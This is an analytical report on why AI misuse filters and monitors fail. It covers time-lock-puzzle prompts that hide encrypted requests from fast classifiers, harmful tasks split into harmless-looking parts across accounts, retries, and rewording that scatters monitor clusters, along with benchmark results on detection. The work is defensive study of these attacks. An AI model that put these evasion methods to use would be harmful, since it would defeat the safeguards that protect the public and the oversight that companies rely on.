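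Mathematicians call such a question *undecidable*. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Glukhov and colleagues apply it to AI safeguards and conclude that no filter can reliably tell from a program's text whether its behaviour is permissible. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length.

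Their other argument does hold for texts of limited length. Suppose the model can encode its answers on request, and the company doesn't know which codes the user can read. Any innocent-looking answer might be a forbidden one in code, so a filter that reads only answers must either block everything or risk letting forbidden answers through. The argument doesn't cover filters that also read the request, such as exchange classifiers. It also requires a disguised answer, so it doesn't apply to a laundering stage that only rewords requests.

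Undecidability sets no minimum error rate for a real classifier. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce every finite text and the policy is undecidable, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, but those texts can still be a tiny share of what the model actually writes. It also shows that for any pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as the company likes. If the company caps the length of answers, a perfect filter exists in principle, because it could be a finite list, although no general method can produce that list.

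A filter's low average error rate is less reassuring when someone is searching for its errors. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 requests comes from an attacker, and 10% of those get a forbidden answer past the filter. Then one request in 100,000 leads to a forbidden answer, however well the filter handles everyone else's requests.

A company can avoid the problem when the harm comes from an action rather than a text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions without error if it observes every action a program takes and can stop each one. If the film service kept its scripts in one folder, a monitor could block every attempt to open that folder without predicting what any program would do. This helps with AI agents that work on computers the company controls, but not with written instructions, because the harm is done once the user has the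 text.

### What a fast filter can miss

Ball and colleagues base their theorem about fast filters on *time-lock puzzles*, calculations that take a set amount of time unless the solver knows a secret. To set one, a person multiplies two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, then picks a starting number *r* and a number of steps *t*. The solution is

*r*^(2ᵗ) mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Anyone else has to square *r* repeatedly, *t* times in succession, and using more computers doesn't help. The setter, who knows *p* and *q*, can first replace the exponent with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

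With *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, a solver squares ten times to get 16. The setter divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, keeps the remainder 4, and gets 2⁴ = 16 almost at once. Real puzzles use far larger numbers.

In the proof, the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt hide an encrypted harmful request, and the key is the solution to a puzzle. The model has time to solve the puzzle, so it decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

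The proof assumes that such puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide a message in, and that the filter is much faster than the model and can't inspect the model's inner workings. It also relies on an unusual model, which Ball and colleagues design to look for hidden puzzles and follow the instructions it finds. They prove that such a model can exist but don't show that any company's model behaves this way. They defend the contrived design by pointing out that other contrived weaknesses in computer security have become real, as in 2016, when thieves used a flaw once considered theoretical to steal more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that a related weakness exists in unmodified production models.

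The theorem still has limited bearing on laundering. A weak model that rewords a request in plain prose hides nothing that takes long computation to uncover. Better training can help fill gaps in a small classifier's knowledge, but it can't make a time-lock puzzle faster to solve. Activation probes also fall outside the theorem, because they read the results of the model's own computation. The proof therefore doesn't show that probes must fail, though they may still be unreliable.

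Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters that reword a prompt before the model receives it. Some harmful prompts survive the rewording if a watermark exists that can survive the same edits. As described earlier, watermarks in word choice mostly fade after a full rewrite, so a company would probably destroy a message hidden in word choice if it gave the model only a thorough rewrite of the prompt.

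Another of their theorems covers filters on answers, and it holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. The harm in that proof is one that no efficient program can recognise in the text, and it becomes apparent only from the consequences. Someone who rewords a request for instructions to get it past a filter needs an answer that people can understand, so the theorem is more relevant to subtly bad advice than to dangerous know-how.

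Experiments provide little evidence about where the practical limit lies. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) found that the rate of harmful outputs fell as filters were given more computation, then levelled off above zero. Most of their filters used keywords and simple rules, and they also used a keyword rule to classify outputs as harmful, so the result is weak evidence about trained classifiers.

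### Harmful tasks made of harmless requests

Splitting a task doesn't depend on any weakness in the filter, but it helps only if the parts contain something the user lacks and the user knows how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues observe that any forbidden text consists of letters, and that a model is allowed to output each letter. But a user who could put the letters in the right order would already know the text.

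Both conditions held when two models together wrote deliberately flawed code in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that harmless-looking outputs from a safeguarded model were enough to recover about 40% of the capability gap between a weaker model and a stronger one.

Criminals have used the approach too. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes a campaign against about thirty targets in which attackers gave Anthropic's coding agent small tasks that looked like ordinary security work. Anthropic later identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

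Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested whether classifiers can recognise the parts of a split task. They wrote 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, such as altering company records, and used GPT-4o to divide each into about six parts. Three guard models then classified each part separately and labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of them harmless. People who checked 150 parts agreed with these labels 95% to 99% of the time. The labels were therefore mostly correct, and a stricter guard model would have had to block requests that people also consider harmless.

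The few flagged parts offer some protection, because stopping one part can stop the task. If a guard had an independent 3% chance of flagging each part, it would flag at least one part in about one task in six.

Six of the seven agents refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks, but only 6% to 17% of the split ones. They completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks and between 43% and 68% of the split ones. Most of the remaining failures came from mistakes in using the software. A small Llama model without refusals attempted every whole task and completed none, so an unrestricted weak model wasn't enough for these tasks.

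This test doesn't show that a weak model could have done the splitting, because GPT-4o did it. The splitting also involved some disguise, so not every part was a request an innocent user would plausibly make.

### Judging one user's requests together

A monitor needs to see messages together to catch harm that comes from their combination. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to test this. Its questions had to be ones that a weak model couldn't answer, a safeguarded model refused, and capable models without safeguards could answer. Only 50 of 4,800 machine-written biology questions met all three conditions. Classifiers had to distinguish parts of these questions from parts of related questions that safeguarded models answer.

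Llama Guard 3 did only slightly better than guessing on single parts, with an AUROC of 0.60. Retraining on examples raised this to 0.76. The researchers then kept a list of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model judge the list as a whole.

| Model | AUROC, single requests | AUROC, a user's most suspicious requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, retrained | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

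The larger model gained far more from the extra context. Under the bell curves used earlier, its improvement would raise detection from about 6% to about 21% at a 1% false-positive rate, but most harmful users would still go unnoticed.

A flag is weaker evidence of harm when the same user also sends many harmless requests. Suppose a classifier catches half of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones (invented numbers). If a user sends equal numbers of both, 91% of the flags are correct. If the user sends 100 harmless requests for each harmful one, only 9% are correct. Brown and colleagues found that such dilution drove the precision of their single-request classifier towards zero. Judging users instead of requests helped, but dilution still raised false positives considerably. Judging users also assumes that the company can trace every request to the right user.

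A monitor also has to raise the alarm in time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 records of AI agents at work, including 582 in which a user splits a harmful task into three to thirteen requests. Each harmful record has a marked window that runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the goal.

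One monitor read the whole conversation and judged the agent's latest action. It caught 94% of the split tasks at a 10% false-positive rate, with an AUROC of 0.95. At its best setting, its first flag fell inside the correct window for only 43% of tasks, and the best monitor tested reached 50%. Most mistimed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. Early flags interrupt people before the agent has done anything wrong, though a company might accept that.

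A simpler monitor that read only the agent's latest message still caught 78% of these tasks. The agent in each record carried out the whole task, so it usually took at least one openly harmful step. A user who combines the answers elsewhere may never request such a step. These detection rates are probably also too favourable because they were measured at a 10% false-positive rate, far above what companies accept, and because one model wrote all the agents' messages.

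### Searching across accounts

A user can spread requests across several accounts so that no single account looks suspicious. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes a monitor that looks for related requests across all accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. An embedding model then turns the conversation so far into a vector, and the system adds it to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. If the request is very suspicious, or if several moderately suspicious conversations have accumulated in its cluster, a language model reads the cluster's most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to refuse.

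In the film example, the questions about who appears in the last scene and who survives the shipwreck would probably fall into one cluster about the film's ending, even if they came from different accounts.

The researchers split cyberattacks into several requests and hid these in ordinary coding and web-browsing sessions. They counted an attack as caught if the system refused at least one of the harmful requests in it.

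| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The monitor that searched across accounts did better in both settings and caused almost no delay for about 99% of requests. But its advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a real service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Interrupting 1.47% of harmless conversations would also be a serious drawback at that scale.

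Six testers with full access to the monitor's workings attacked it for two months. They found that changing the vocabulary could scatter the parts of one attack across several clusters and delay review. Rewording can therefore hide the connection between requests as well as the meaning of each one. In response, the researchers made the monitor compare each request with several related clusters instead of one.

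In testing, the monitor also unexpectedly caught many ordinary attacks that didn't involve splitting, because people reused variants of the same attack across accounts. Someone who launders a request and tries one wording after another would leave a similar series of near-copies.

### When the company can't link accounts

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* examines the hardest case, in which a user spreads requests over accounts that the company can't connect and combines the answers elsewhere. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful task. The accounts may belong to three strangers or to one person, and the requests, account details and timing may be identical either way. Any filter would then make the same decisions in both cases, although only one is harmful. Output classifiers and activation probes can't help, because the outputs and activations they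 read are produced from the same requests.

The paper turns this into an exact trade-off. Suppose that harmless users ask for the same parts as the attacker, that the company can't tell the two apart, and that everyone tries once. To stop a task, the company has to block only one of its parts, and the cheapest choice is the part that the fewest harmless users want. Let *D* be the number of harmless requests for these cheapest parts, added up over all tasks, and let *B* be the number of harmless requests that the company is willing to block. The lowest attack success rate that it can guarantee for every task is

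success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

The researchers built a test set of 91 programming tasks with 365 parts, and 11,393 harmless requests that ask for the same parts. In this set, *D* is 1,998, so stopping every attack means blocking 17.5% of the harmless requests. If the company may block only 1%, or about 114 of them, attacks on the least protected task still succeed 94% of the time.

The result changes if the harmless users who ask for a certain part keep returning through accounts the company knows, while the attacker always uses new ones. The company can then block the first request from each unfamiliar account. In the test set, this stops every attack while blocking only 0.8% of matched harmless requests. The outcome therefore depends on how harmless requests are grouped into accounts, as well as on how well the company understands them.

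Retries undo most of this advantage. To withhold a part, the company has to block every attempt to get it, and harmless users also try again, so stopping each attack means blocking more requests. With recognisable harmless users and a 1% limit on blocking, the attack success rate rises from zero to 37% after two attempts and 92% after sixteen. If the company counts each harmless user at most once, and only if all of that user's attempts fail, the theoretical limit looks less severe and retries don't change it.

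Retries also help attackers when a defence blocks them inconsistently. Suppose, for illustration, that a task has six parts and each attempt at a part has an independent 50% chance of passing. With one attempt per part, the attacker has a less than 2% chance of getting all six. With five attempts per part, the chance is 83%. Attackers can also learn which kinds of request pass. In the paper's simulations, an attacker who learned only from whether each request was allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who never adapted.

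The experiments closely match the situation this report examines. The attacker, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with its refusals removed, planned how to split the tasks but couldn't complete them alone. Two commercial models refused every task when asked directly, but the service answered every part when asked separately. The researchers allowed each defence to block at most 1% of matched harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones.

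The study compared ten policies: no defence, eight that a company could build, and one given perfect information about which part each request provides. The table gives results for one attempt, first on 20 families of related tasks drawn from the same sources as the defences' training data, then on 11 new families.

| Policy | Attack success | Matched harmless requests blocked | Attack success, new families | Matched harmless requests blocked, new families |
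|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word patterns in single requests | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian on single requests | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Comparison with similar past requests | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters across accounts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Judge with descriptions of the tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
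| Judge with a record of parts supplied | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known parts | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of each request | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

Every policy either failed to stop most attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. On the new families, attacks on the policies that stayed within both limits succeeded at least 99% of the time after one attempt and always after two. Even a policy with perfect knowledge of each request stopped the attacks only by blocking more than a fifth of the matched harmless requests. In a reference calculation, a policy that knows who will receive each answer stopped every attack and blocked no harmless requests.

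The policy that clusters requests across accounts adapts the monitor described above, which caught most attacks in its own test. The harmless traffic probably explains much of the difference in results. The earlier test used ordinary coding and browsing sessions, whereas here many harmless users wanted exactly what the attacker wanted. When the researchers reduced these harmless requests to one per attack request, the judge with a running summary stayed within the limits and cut attack success to 40%, although success rose to 84% after five attempts. Real traffic may lie anywhere between these extremes. Public data don't show which accounts belong together or who combines the answers. The tasks and matched requests were also synthetic.

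The verdict also depends on the 1% limit, which applies only to requests for the same parts. Those may be a small share of traffic. If they made up 1% of harmless requests, blocking 17.5% of them would affect fewer than two in every 1,000 harmless requests. A company might accept that for its most dangerous subjects, much as Anthropic accepts a wide safety margin in cybersecurity, though nearly all of the burden would fall on people who need those parts for legitimate work.

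### What identity checks and vetted access could add

An identity check could give the company the information that these monitors lack. If each person can hold only one account, the company can link all of that person's requests, and a blocked user can't return under a new account. Even a partial check makes an attack harder. Someone who splits a task into six parts and uses a new account for each attempt, with up to five attempts per part, may need 30 accounts. That is easy if accounts are free, but not if each requires a payment card or an identity document. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* lists payment, reputation, rate limits and privacy-preserving credentials as possible ways to link requests or limit retries, but tests none of them.

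Under vetted access, the company checks who certain users are and why they need sensitive help, then applies looser safeguards to them and stricter ones to everyone else. This would make harmless users recognisable, which in the theorem allows defence with little sacrifice. A security researcher with an approved account could ask for a part that the company withholds from unknown accounts. Glukhov and colleagues similarly recommend access controls that separate trusted users from untrusted ones.

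Neither measure ties a request to the person who eventually uses the answer. Criminals can borrow or steal accounts, and several people can pool what they learn. A user can also send different parts of a task to different companies, which would notice only if they shared information about their customers. Brown and colleagues describe a fraudulent employment scheme in which the attackers concealed their locations and used OpenAI's models through dozens of accounts. OpenAI's report indicated that understanding the scheme's full scope would require information from other organisations.

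Users lose more privacy as a monitor covers more messages and accounts. To link requests, a company has to store and compare conversations, and with an identity check it can attach a legal name to each one. People may then avoid asking about an illness or a dispute with an employer. A monitor that works across accounts can also block someone because of what strangers asked, and the company can't fully explain the decision without revealing the strangers' conversations. Privacy-preserving credentials could help by letting people prove they hold only one account without giving their names, but the company would still have a record of everything they asked from that account.

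Pramod and colleagues, who call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", tested monitors on conversations in which the agent refused at the first point where it would otherwise have done something harmful. Most versions of the monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. If a flag triggered human review, staff would read many conversations in which the agent had already prevented the harm.

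Ordinary users would also lose access unevenly. Treating unfamiliar accounts with suspicion affects newcomers most, and vetting favours people whose employer or university can vouch for them. A student, an independent researcher or someone without identity documents may look much like an attacker with a new account. A company could spare most people by requiring identification only for dangerous subjects. But the parts of a split task may be ordinary programming questions, on subjects the company wouldn't think to restrict.
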